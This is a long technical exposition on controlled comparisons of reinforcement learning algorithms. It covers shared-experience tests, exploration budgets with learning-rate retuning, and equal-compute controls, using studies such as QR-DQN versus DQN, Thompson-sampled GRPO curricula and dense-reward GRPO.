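QR-DQN scores 35.5 points higher than standard DQN. Both had the same data, so exploration can't explain the difference, but hyperparameters still could. QR-DQN uses the Adam optimiser, while standard DQN uses the older RMSProp. Switching DQN to Adam raises its score by 28.5 points, or 80% of the difference. A reader who saw only the first and third rows would probably credit the improvement to QR-DQN's way of predicting returns, when most of it came from the optimiser.

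The test has a serious cost if better exploration is the merit that an author claims. Suppose A beats B because it reaches rewards that B never sees. Giving B all of A's experience removes that advantage, and the two may then perform equally well. It would be wrong to conclude that A's original lead was an artefact. Even for algorithms that nobody recommends for their exploration, results on shared data may not carry over to ordinary training. REM led QR-DQN by about five points on the saved data, but when both collected their own experience they performed about equally well. (The online version of REM used a different network design, which may account for some of this.)

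Shared experience can also put an algorithm at a disadvantage unrelated to its learning rule. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents with an improved version of DQN. In each pair, the active agent played the game, and the passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order. The two differed only in their initial weights. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse.

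Their explanation is that the passive agent can overrate an action that the active agent rarely takes. An agent that played for itself would try the action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but the passive agent never gets that correction. Extra updates on the same data made its performance worse, so it was not simply undertrained. The problem shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half of it did.

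If B does badly on A's experience, a second copy of A might have done just as badly, so the test needs a passive copy of A as a control. In one example from Ostrovski and colleagues, QR-DQN learned passively from their DQN agent's play on four games. It matched the active agent on *Space Invaders* and beat it on *Breakout*. On the other two games it was less stable than the passive DQN or fell further behind the active agent, so neither learning rule was clearly better.

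Agarwal and colleagues largely avoided this problem, probably because their dataset was large and varied. It contained 50 million steps per game from every stage of training, whereas the passive agents learned from a memory of the latest million steps. When trained on a random 10% of the dataset, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online DQN on most of the five games tested. With 1%, their performance collapsed, so small shared datasets are a poor basis for comparing learning rules.

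On-policy algorithms such as PPO and GRPO are harder to test in this way, because their updates assume that a recent version of the same policy produced the batch. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, which studies language models that learn from preferences between pairs of answers, by using a loss function that works both online and offline. The online version did better. To test whether this was because it had seen a wider range of answers, they saved all the answers from the online run, shuffled them and trained the offline version on them. This made little difference to the gap on three of the four tasks but nearly closed it on the fourth.

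Poor tuning of the offline version is an unlikely explanation, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for it and mostly kept the online version at one configuration. The order of the data did matter. Training on the saved answers in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model, the data and the loss are the same. Two algorithms trained on the same experiences may therefore not have had an equal chance to learn, if one got each experience when its policy could learn from it and the other got them in random order.

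An experiment can equalise experience and still measure exploration by letting each agent learn from both its own experience and the other agent's. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) did this with two language models that played sequences of ten number-guessing games. The hidden numbers in a sequence came from a small set, which a model could work out from earlier games. One model had been trained on full sequences and the other on single games. In the test, one model played the first few games, then either the same model or the other one played the rest with the full record of earlier play.

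Changing only the first player measures exploration. When the model trained on sequences played first, later scores improved by 0.7–17.4%. Changing only the second player measures how well a model uses the information it is given, and in that role the same model improved scores by 13–30%. Most of its advantage in this game therefore came from using information better, but it also explored better, which a test on a single shared record could not have shown.

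The two abilities also interact. When the switch came after four games, the better explorer raised later scores by 14.2% if the weaker model took over, but by only 2.5% if the stronger one did. Mittal and colleagues report both figures because a single figure for the value of exploration would have been misleading. Their models kept the same weights throughout the test and learned only from the record they were given. Applying the design to DQN or PPO would instead mean training each algorithm on its own data and on the other's, with passive copies as controls, which would take several times as much compute as the original comparison.

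## Whether a ranking holds at other exploration budgets

Training both algorithms on shared experience removes exploration from the comparison. Another way to test the objection is to give both algorithms a larger exploration budget. If B lost to A only because it had too few attempts to find reward, B should catch up when both get more attempts. The main experiment of this kind repeats the comparison at several exploration budgets and retunes each algorithm's learning rate at each one.

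### The budget-by-learning-rate experiment

Suppose a paper reports that algorithm A beats algorithm B after 10,000 rollouts. To test whether the ranking depends on the budget, a researcher picks at least two larger budgets, say 30,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and trains each algorithm at each budget with three or more learning rates. If the best rate is the highest or lowest tried, the researcher keeps adding rates beyond it until the best rate has a worse one on each side. The researcher then reruns the best rate for each algorithm and budget with new seeds, as in any sweep.

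This gives one curve per algorithm, showing its score at each budget with the learning rate that works best for it at that budget. With two algorithms, three budgets, three rates and three seeds, the experiment takes 54 runs, not counting any extra rates or fresh seeds.

A researcher can enlarge the exploration budget by running training for longer, which adds policy updates, or by collecting more rollouts per update, which makes each update less noisy without changing the number of updates. The two methods can give different answers about whether a ranking holds. Longer runs also affect anything that follows a schedule. If DQN lowers epsilon over the first million frames, for example, the researcher has to decide whether a run ten times as long should lower it over ten million.

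### Four patterns

The table shows four ways A's lead over B might change, with invented figures in percentage points.

| Pattern | Lead at 10,000 rollouts | At 30,000 | At 100,000 | Effect on the budget objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 20 | 9 | 1 | It holds, and A's advantage is speed |
| The gap stays | 20 | 19 | 21 | It fails over this range |
| The gap grows | 20 | 28 | 35 | It fails, and the original result understated A's lead |
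| The ranking reverses | 20 | 4 | −12 | It holds, and B is better with a large budget |

The original result is still useful if the gap closes at larger budgets, since A still beats B within 10,000 rollouts. The gap may also close because scores have a ceiling. If A already scores 95% at the smallest budget, it has little room to improve, and B will catch up as it learns the task. Repeating the comparison on a harder task would test for this. Another useful measure is the number of rollouts each method needs to reach a given score. If B needs three times as many as A at every score, A keeps the same efficiency advantage over B throughout training, even though the difference in scores shrinks.

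A gap that stays the same across budgets counts against the objection only if B was finding reward. If B scores zero at all three budgets, even the largest may have been too small, which could easily happen in Osband and colleagues' grid task. The logs will show whether B found any reward.

When the gap grows with the budget, A is making better use of the additional experience, or B has stopped improving. A plateau in B's curve is good evidence that a shortage of rollouts didn't cause B to underperform A, but another hyperparameter might be limiting B. The experiment retunes only the learning rate, so a network that is too small would limit B at every budget.

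If the ranking reverses between budgets, any claim that either algorithm is better must state the budget at which it holds. A is still the better choice for someone who can run only 10,000 rollouts.

### Why a new budget needs a new learning rate

The best learning rate depends on how long training lasts and how noisy the updates are. If a researcher changes the budget but keeps the old rates, the new comparison may be unfair in a way the original wasn't.

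A simple model of training illustrates the problem. Suppose an algorithm adjusts a single number towards its best value by noisy gradient descent, starting at a distance of 1. After T updates with learning rate η, the expected squared error is approximately

e^(−2ηT) + ηs/2,

where s is the variance of the noise in each update. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and a high learning rate removes it quickly. The second comes from the noise, and it shrinks only if the learning rate falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate, η = ln(4T/s) / 2T, which is lower for longer runs.

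Suppose A has a noise variance of 0.4 and B has one of 4, and we tune both for 100 updates. The best rates are 0.035 for A and 0.023 for B. The table compares keeping those rates for 1,000 updates with choosing new ones.

| | A's error | B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updates, tuned | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 updates, old rates | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 updates, retuned | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

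If the learning rates stay the same when the budget rises from 100 to 1,000 updates, most of the gap between the algorithms remains, and a researcher would conclude that B's worse result had little to do with the length of training. With new learning rates, the gap falls by 86%. The old rates were sensible for 100 updates, but by 1,000 updates each algorithm's own noise keeps its error from falling further, and B's noise is greater.

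Reinforcement learning is much less orderly than this model, and the error can go in either direction. A learning rate that was safe for a short run may make a policy collapse in a long one, which would create a gap instead of preserving one. A larger batch makes the updates less noisy, so an algorithm can often use a higher learning rate, and keeping the old one wastes some of the extra rollouts.

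### The Thompson-sampled curriculum study

The fullest example of the experiment is Koyluoglu's study of November 2026, which compares two ways of choosing prompts for GRPO. Uniform sampling picks prompts at random, while the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC) favours prompts likely to produce both correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times, and TSC sorts the prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each bin, TSC keeps a probability distribution over how much rewards vary within a group of answers to the same prompt. To choose a prompt, it draws a value from each bin's distribution and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest value.

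Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with both methods in ten batch configurations, each defined by the number of prompts per step and the number of rollouts per prompt. Every run lasted 250 steps, with 16 to 128 rollouts per step depending on the configuration, so the total budget per run ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 rollouts. Koyluoglu tried at least three learning rates for each method in each configuration, adding more until the best one was no longer at the edge of the range. Running all 84 combinations of configuration, method and learning rate with two seeds each took 168 runs and about 850 GPU-hours.

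The next table gives accuracy on 500 held-out problems, on which the untrained model scores 37.5%. The middle columns show the accuracy of each method's best configuration at each budget, and the last column shows TSC's lead averaged over all configurations at that budget.

| Rollouts | Configurations | Uniform, best | TSC, best | TSC's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 |
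| 8,000 | 2 | 40.70% | 40.77% | +0.36 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 41.64% | 42.25% | +0.77 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 41.59% | 42.94% | +1.17 |

Uniform sampling stopped improving at 41.6%, while TSC reached 42.3% with 16,000 rollouts and 42.9% with 32,000. The ranking appears to reverse, and the gap then appears to grow. A shortage of rollouts does not explain uniform sampling's loss over this range, since doubling its budget from 16,000 to 32,000 did not improve its result.

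Retuning was necessary because the two methods had different best learning rates in four of the ten configurations. With eight prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, TSC's best rate was eight times uniform sampling's. When both methods use a rate of 10⁻⁵, TSC's average lead is 0.26 points, and when both use 2 × 10⁻⁵, it is 1.31 points. Each average covers only the configurations in which both methods ran at that rate. With each method at its own best rate, TSC's average lead over all ten configurations is 0.64 points. Testing only one shared rate could therefore have produced a negligible lead or one about twice the tuned lead. A poor rate can also lower the score more than the choice of method does. In the smallest configuration, doubling uniform sampling's rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered its score from 40.95% to 36.89%, below the score without training.

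The methods also worked best with opposite batch shapes. At 128 rollouts per step, uniform sampling did best with four prompts and 32 rollouts each, and TSC with 32 prompts and four rollouts each. Uniform sampling needs many rollouts per prompt to get a mixture of right and wrong answers, whereas TSC has already chosen prompts likely to give such a mixture. If a comparison uses only one shape, that choice can therefore decide which method leads. Uniform sampling leads by 0.33 points with four prompts and 16 rollouts each, and TSC leads by 2.07 points with 32 prompts and four rollouts each.

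#### How firm the pattern is

Each setting was run with only two seeds. From the differences between paired seeds, Koyluoglu estimates that a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.80 points, so chance alone can produce a lead of up to about 1.56 points in one configuration. Only two of the ten leads are larger than that. The deficit at 4,000 rollouts and the 1.30-point difference between the best TSC score and the best uniform one are both smaller. The average leads are stronger evidence, at 1.17 points across the four largest configurations (2.9 standard errors from zero) and 0.64 points overall (2.5 standard errors).

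A change in the lead is harder to measure than the lead itself, because it depends on four averages instead of two. With n seeds per average, its standard error is 0.80 × √(4/n), or 1.13 points for two seeds. With an error that large, a steady one-point lead could easily appear to have doubled or disappeared in an experiment with one configuration at each of two budgets. Measuring the change to within about one point would take ten seeds per average.

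Much of the apparent growth in TSC's lead in the last column may be due to the number of prompts per step rather than the budget. TSC does better with more prompts, and the only configuration at 4,000 rollouts uses four per step, while those at 32,000 use 15 on average. With four prompts per step, TSC's lead is −1.36, −0.21, −0.33 and +0.94 as the budget rises. With eight, it is +0.93, +2.01 and +0.80, which shows no trend.

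TSC also kept its lead in longer runs, though the lead shrank. Koyluoglu continued two configurations to 1,000 steps and averaged the scores from step 600 onwards. The lead fell from 2.01 points at 250 steps to 1.33 in one configuration, and from 2.07 to 1.07 in the other. In each configuration, both TSC runs still beat both uniform runs. The longer runs kept the learning rates that had been best at 250 steps, which may explain part of the drop.

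On a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the gap almost disappeared at a larger budget. With eight prompts per step, TSC scored 57.60% and uniform sampling 55.73% after 32,000 rollouts. With 64 prompts per step and 256,000 rollouts, they scored 57.57% and 57.55%. This comparison had one seed per method, and both methods used the same learning rate at the larger budget. Even so, it suggests that someone who can run eight times as many rollouts may not need the curriculum. In a third experiment, on a financial research agent, TSC reached 62.8% after 1,280 rollouts and improved no further, while uniform sampling ended at 63.2% after 2,816. If this single run per method is representative, TSC learns faster on that task but does not reach a higher final score.

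The size of TSC's lead also depends on LoRA rank, which the sweep did not vary. The runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and the rank determines how many there are. When Koyluoglu doubled the rank in one configuration and retuned the learning rates, uniform sampling's score hardly changed, but TSC's lead fell from 2.01 points to 0.48.

The budget figures also leave out the initial sorting, which takes 303,760 rollouts, more than nine times as many as the longest of the 250-step runs. Koyluoglu points out that later runs on the same prompts can reuse the result. For someone who plans only one run, though, TSC's budget is far larger than uniform sampling's once the sorting is counted. Giving uniform sampling more rollouts may not make up the difference, since it used 128,000 in the longer runs and still averaged only 41.2% late in training.

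TSC's curriculum removed between 55% and 96% of zero-variance groups, depending on the configuration, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. A log showing that one method received more useful groups than another is therefore not enough to explain why it scored higher.

### Checks that change only the budget

Most papers that test a second budget keep everything else fixed. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of GRPO that samples some answers to each prompt at a low temperature and the rest at a high one, and uses the difference in reward to judge whether exploring helped. With four rollouts per prompt, this method averaged 69.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for GRPO. With eight, the scores were 69.1% and 67.9%.

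Lin and colleagues' lead over GRPO halved, from 2.4 points to 1.2, when the budget doubled from four rollouts to eight. They describe the advantage as stable, but they compare the 1.2 points with their 1.4-point lead over DAPO, the strongest baseline at four rollouts. The gap may be starting to close, or GRPO's learning rate may have suited the larger groups better, since the paper reports no retuning for the new budget. The drop could also be chance. On AIME 2024, one of the six benchmarks, repeated evaluations at four rollouts had a standard deviation of about four points for each method.

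GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt still scored 1.5 points below TGRL with four. If the difference is real, doubling GRPO's rollouts at this learning rate is not enough to match TGRL.

*CoBA-RL* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar comparison in its results over several budgets. Its method gives more rollouts to easier prompts early in training and shifts them to harder ones as the model improves. With 2,048 rollouts per step it reached 45.52%, while GRPO reached 42.78% with 4,096. It also outperformed both GRPO and the reallocation method of Li and colleagues at every budget tested.

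A curve is better evidence than a single extra budget, but Yao and colleagues report only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for the whole curve. They say they used a looser upper clipping limit for their own method and their version of Li and colleagues' method, but don't mention it for GRPO. If GRPO ran with the ordinary limit, some of its deficit at every budget may come from clipping. The comparison with Li and colleagues' method avoids this problem. In the main experiment on the same model, Yao and colleagues' method leads Li and colleagues' by 1.39 points and GRPO by 4.54.

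### Atari rankings with little and much data

Two interaction budgets became standard in Atari research, one 500 times the other. Older algorithms trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million interactions at four frames each, while the benchmark introduced with SimPLe allows 100,000 interactions. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that many papers assumed the best algorithms at the large budget would also be the strongest baselines at the small one.

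Korkmaz trained seven versions of DQN at both budgets. The dueling version, from 2016, estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. C51, IQN and QR-DQN predict the whole distribution of possible returns, and algorithms of this type had achieved state-of-the-art results at 200 million frames. The table gives results for five of the seven after 100,000 interactions, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

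| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

Dueling has a much higher median score than the algorithms that predict distributions. C51 and double DQN have slightly higher mean scores than dueling, probably because they do very well on a few games. The reversal between budgets is therefore clearer for QR-DQN and IQN, which score below dueling on all three measures, than for C51.

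This matters for DRQ, which adds image augmentation to the dueling algorithm. DRQ's original paper reported scores 82% higher than those of the modified Rainbow that van Hasselt and colleagues had tuned for short runs, and 35% higher than Kielak's. It did not compare DRQ with plain dueling. Korkmaz finds that DRQ's published scores are only about 11% better than dueling's, and that dueling beats a later reimplementation of DRQ by 15%. These results show that most of the 82% came from the choice of baseline, but they don't establish that augmentation hurts, because one implementation of DRQ beats dueling and the other loses to it.

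#### Whether the settings suited each budget

Korkmaz used separate settings for the two budgets, but does not describe retuning individual algorithms. At 100,000 interactions, every baseline ran with DRQ's hyperparameters. These were chosen for an algorithm built on dueling, so they may suit dueling better than they suit C51 or IQN. The ranking of the seven algorithms could therefore be partly a hyperparameter artefact, and a sweep of each algorithm's learning rate at the small budget would test this. The comparison between dueling and DRQ is more reliable, because the shared settings should favour DRQ if they favour either.

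*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024), by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, examines whether hyperparameters selected at 100,000 interactions still work with more data, and whether those selected for one agent work for another. It studies two agents that researchers had tuned for the 100,000-interaction benchmark, one of them the modified Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues. It considers each hyperparameter separately from the algorithm, which matters because some settings may carry over to a new budget when others don't. Rainbow's usual delay of 20,000 steps before learning, for example, doesn't carry over to the short benchmark. If nobody has checked whether inherited settings suit a new budget, it is safer to treat the resulting ranking as a comparison of configurations rather than algorithms.

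#### What the theorem assumes

Korkmaz also proves that rankings can reverse in principle. The proof builds on an earlier result about agents that predict returns as a weighted sum of d features. For episodes of a fixed length, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over K episodes is about

d√K + √d · I · K.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy, and the inherent Bellman error, I, measures how poorly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the regret from learning d weights, and the second is the regret from inadequate features. The second grows faster because more data can't fix the features.

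For example, a small model might have 10 features and an error of 0.0316, and a large one 100 features and an error of 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a regret of about 2,000 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one, because the small model has fewer weights to learn. The two are equal at a million episodes. After 100 million, the small model's regret is about 10.1 million and the large one's is 2 million, because the error from the small model's cruder features has accumulated.

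This is a plausible account of why simpler algorithms might do better with little data. But the theorem assumes linear features, episodes of fixed length and rewards without discounting, none of which describes a deep network playing Atari. It also concerns worst-case regret over families of tasks, so the hardest task for the small model may not be the hardest for the large one. Korkmaz concludes that performance with plentiful data carries no relevant information about performance with little. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the ranking at one budget doesn't guarantee the ranking at another.

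#### Exploration bonuses on a common agent

An earlier Atari study shows that the agent used with an exploration method can matter as much as the budget. Researchers had proposed several novelty bonuses similar to RND, often reporting striking scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested the bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, so that only the exploration method differed.

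The newer bonuses kept little of their advantage, with no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on a set of seven games known to be hard to explore. On games where exploration is easy, bonuses sometimes did worse than the epsilon-greedy rule. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm, Rainbow, so a bonus that failed in their tests may still help another agent. But when a paper introduces a new bonus together with a new agent or a longer run, readers can't attribute its score to the bonus without a comparison of this kind.

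### The order in which to run the checks

Few critics or authors have 850 GPU-hours available to answer one objection. Starting with the checks that need the least compute often makes the larger ones unnecessary. The compute figures below are estimates for one of Koyluoglu's middle-sized configurations, where a run takes about 4.5 GPU-hours. They assume that a run four times as long takes four times the compute.

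| Check | New runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs and any existing sweep | None | 0 |
| Repeat both reported configurations with two new seeds | 4 | 18 |
| Try four more learning rates for the loser, two seeds each | 8 | 36 |
| Give the loser four times the budget, with three learning rates and two seeds | 6 | 108 |
| Train both at one, two and four times the budget, with three rates and two seeds | 36 | 378 |

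If the logs show that the lower-scoring method never found reward, the researcher can skip the learning-rate sweep at the original budget. If it found plenty of reward, the sweep should come before the larger budget. In either case, both configurations are worth rerunning with new seeds, because a lead that disappears needs no further explanation.

Giving only the losing algorithm a larger budget is a useful shortcut. If B has four times as many rollouts and its own best learning rate, and still scores below A's original result, the objection fails up to that budget without any new runs of A. If B now matches or passes A's original score, we can't tell which of the four patterns applies, because A might have improved too. It is then necessary to train both algorithms at several budgets, with more seeds if the lead is small. The comparison should also report how much time and computation each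 method uses per rollout, since these can differ.

The researcher should decide before the first run which budgets to test and how small a lead counts as a tie. Otherwise, they may be tempted to add budgets until their preferred algorithm wins. Testing can stop if a check explains the gap, in which case the researcher adds the missing condition to the claim. It can also stop if the losing algorithm, run with its own best learning rate at every planned budget, still trails by more than the margin set for a tie. After that, anyone who asks for a larger budget should give a reason to expect a different result, such as the losing algorithm's curve still rising after the winner's has levelled off.

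## Equal-compute controls

Two algorithms that collect the same number of rollouts can need very different amounts of computation. An equal-compute control gives every method the same amount of a stated resource, such as GPU-hours. The choice of resource matters because the best method given equal numbers of updates may not be the best given equal time.

### What "equal compute" can mean

| Matched resource | Question it answers | Methods it tends to favour |
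|---|---|---|
| Updates | Which method gains more from each update? | Those that spend heavily on each update |
| Environment steps | Which needs less interaction? | Those that make many updates per step |
| Generated tokens | Which makes better use of what the model writes? | Those that reuse answers or add work that generates no text |
| GPU-hours | Which learns more on this hardware and software? | Those that run efficiently in large parallel batches |
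| Total cost, with tuning | Which is better for someone who has no good settings yet? | Those that work at their defaults |

Matching the number of updates suits a researcher who wants to study the update rule alone. But it ignores how much data and compute each update uses, so a method can score higher by collecting ten times as much experience before each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends also reporting environment steps, passes over each batch and any reuse of old data.

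Environment steps are the natural budget when interaction is scarce, as on a real robot. They don't measure the computation used to learn from each step, which was unusually high in Kielak's modified Rainbow. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) finds that off-policy algorithms can reach a given score with less data and more computation, or with more data and less computation, depending on the ratio of updates to data. That ratio is a hyperparameter, so an algorithm's apparent data efficiency depends partly on how it was set.

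Algorithms can rank differently when each is given the same amount of time. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2, which need fewer interactions. PPO often reached high scores sooner because it collected experience in 2,048 parallel environments. SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their default configurations, so the result applies only to those set-ups. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) improved SAC until it matched PPO's return on simulated legged robots, but SAC still took longer. SAC made far more updates per environment step and needed a learning rate about a tenth as high.

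Few papers count the compute used for tuning. *LLMZero* (2026), which uses a language-model agent to search for training settings, does so by plotting the test score of the best run so far against the GPU-hours used by the whole search.

One set of runs can be used for comparisons under several of these budgets if the log records updates, tokens and time at every evaluation. This works best with a constant learning rate, because if the rate falls to zero by the end of a run, a score taken halfway through comes from an unfinished schedule.

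### A reward that uses 91% of the tokens

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared methods at equal updates, equal tokens and equal training time. They trained six models of up to four billion parameters on mathematics problems, in 1,668 runs that took 1,468 GPU-hours.

Their main subject was dense rewards. Plain GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a solution that goes wrong in its last line is penalised for its good steps too. A dense reward gives different parts of the answer different credit. The Monte-Carlo reward does this in four steps:

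1. Cut each answer at five fixed points, which makes six segments.
2. From each cut, have the model finish the answer k times.
3. Use the share of correct finishes as an estimate of the chance of success from that point.
4. Credit each segment with the change in that chance, and add this to GRPO's advantage.

For example, suppose k is 4. If three of the four continuations from the second cut are correct but only one of the four from the third is, the segment between them receives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50.

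The Monte-Carlo reward cuts each answer at five points and samples four continuations from each cut, which makes 20 continuations per answer. If the cuts are evenly spaced and every answer runs to the length limit, the continuations average half the length of a full answer, so all 20 together are as long as ten answers. Continuations therefore make up ten of every 11 tokens, or 91%, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured. The algorithm scores the continuations and then discards them. With the same 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the Monte-Carlo reward made 50.

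### How the ranking reversed

Singh and colleagues expected small effects, so they took steps to avoid mistaking noise for a real difference. Within each study, methods used the same prompts and evaluation samples for a given seed, so the researchers could compare them seed by seed. Before each study, they wrote down their hypotheses, their main comparisons and how small a difference would count as a tie. They kept these plans in internal files instead of a public registry, so the evidence for the timing comes from file records. Of the 34 relevant files, 27 were last changed before the main training runs began, and six of the other seven changed only in their comments.

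On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Monte-Carlo reward led plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points with equal numbers of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points with equal numbers of generated tokens and by 7.8 points with equal training time. The equal-token result was a preregistered main comparison, and the other two were exploratory. The first two figures come from five seeds and the third from a later study with 12 seeds. The table gives results from the later study, which also tried fewer continuations.

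| Continuations per cut | Updates | Lead at equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The deficit is smaller at equal time because a continuation token takes less time to process than an ordinary one. The software generates continuations in large batches, and the model never trains on them. On one H200 chip, training with four continuations per cut used up the token budget in 0.14 hours, while plain GRPO took 0.43 hours.

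The 7.8-point gap was measured at 0.14 hours, when plain GRPO had completed only about a third of its run. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another preregistered study in which every method trained for at least as long as plain GRPO needed to use its whole token budget. They also raised the limit on answer length from 380 to 768 tokens. When plain GRPO had used its budget, the reward with four continuations was 3.3 points behind it. The reward with one continuation was 1.1 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance. A variant based on an earlier method, VinePPO, was level with plain GRPO when the variant used up its own tokens, but its curve had flattened, and it was 1.1 points behind by the time plain GRPO used up its budget. Plain GRPO still led on average, but its lead depended heavily on the length limit and the stopping time.

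Matching token counts can also leave differences in training time uncontrolled. A learned critic, which predicts the chance of success from the model's internal activations, needs no continuations. One version scored 0.7 points higher than plain GRPO at equal tokens. But fitting the critic added nearly a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the same version scored 0.7 points lower.

A test that needs less compute would examine the reward's update on a fixed set of batches without training the model. By one such measure, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update but 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token measure correctly ranked the three versions in the table. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy for five dense rewards, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high. That error is as large as most of the gains they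 were looking for, so the measure is better suited to rejecting compute-heavy ideas than to confirming small improvements.

Dense rewards can win at equal training time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains software-engineering agents with a reward based on restarting a task partway through. After 40 hours on the same eight-GPU machine, its method solved 41.7% of tasks and GRPO solved 36.7%, although GRPO had made more updates. The new method also led at 10, 20 and 30 hours. Finding the step that went wrong may help more in a long software task than in a short mathematics answer.

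### Three controls for prompt selection

Singh and colleagues also tested a method that kept its advantage at equal compute. Their prompt filter draws 24 candidate problems and predicts the model's chance of solving each one. The model then trains on the six problems with predictions nearest one half, plus two others picked at random. Scoring the candidates generates no tokens but takes some time.

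| Model | Seeds | Gain at equal tokens | Gain at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 1.7 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 0.8 points | 0.5 |

Both gains appeared again on fresh seeds and on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used for evaluation. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same training problems. Equal compute rules out the explanation that the filter used more tokens or time, but it leaves other explanations, and the study controlled for three of them.

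#### Random choice among the same candidates

The filter draws 24 problems for every eight it trains on, so it moves through the problem set three times as fast as plain GRPO, which alone might help. The control draws the same 24 candidates but trains on eight picked at random. The control scored 1.7 points below the filter on Qwen3-0.6B, and 1.0 and 0.9 points below it in two studies on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gain therefore came from which problems the filter chose.

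#### A retuned baseline

Plain GRPO might have lost because its learning rate was too low. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, matching the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the rate doubled throughout training lowered both methods' accuracy by about three points. Starting at the doubled rate and reducing it steadily to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter. When both methods used this falling rate, the filter led by only 0.2 points.

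The objection that the baseline was badly tuned still stands after this control. The filter improves training at the original learning rate, but changing one hyperparameter improves it about as much. Nobody tuned the schedule for the filter, so a better schedule might restore the filter's lead.

Whether filtering or retuning takes less time overall depends on how often the researcher will reuse the new rate. A run on Qwen3-0.6B took about 0.57 hours with the filter and 0.52 without it. If finding the better rate takes one extra run, retuning takes less total time from the eleventh run onwards. In practice the search would probably take longer, because one run per rate can't reliably detect a difference of two points.

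#### A strict verifier

The verifier is the program that marks answers. The default verifier looked for a boxed final answer and, if there was none, accepted the last number in the text. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers, which could bias a comparison in either direction. The strict verifier rewards only boxed answers.

In longer runs, the filter's lead was smaller with the strict verifier. With the default verifier and twice the usual token budget, the filter led by 2.1 points over 12 seeds. When Singh and colleagues trained both methods with the strict verifier on the same seeds, the lead was 0.1 points, mainly because plain GRPO improved. Over all 24 seeds in the strict study, the lead was 0.5 points. The change between verifiers was not statistically significant, but with the default verifier plain GRPO had drifted away from boxing its answers far more often than the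 filter, so the 2.1-point lead was probably inflated. At the usual budget, the filter led by 1.9 points with the strict verifier.

#### Predicting where the filter helps

The filter raised the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Koyluoglu's study also found that more of these mixed groups did not guarantee a better model. Based on five settings, Singh and colleagues proposed that the filter helps when the model is likely to fail more than half of the candidates, because choosing problems with a success rate near one half then makes training easier.

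Five of six preregistered predictions based on this rule were correct. Four of those five were that there would be no gain, which was the more common outcome anyway. Two of these four provide the best evidence. For these, the researchers kept the model and problem set the same but aimed the filter at problems with a predicted success rate of 25%, and the gain disappeared on both models.

### Limits of the matched budget

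The Monte-Carlo reward with four continuations used the most tokens per update, and the token budget was 48 times that amount. This allowed the method about 50 updates, so it was judged very early in training. In the study with longer answers, even four times as many tokens did not bring it to the accuracy that plain GRPO reached with the original budget.

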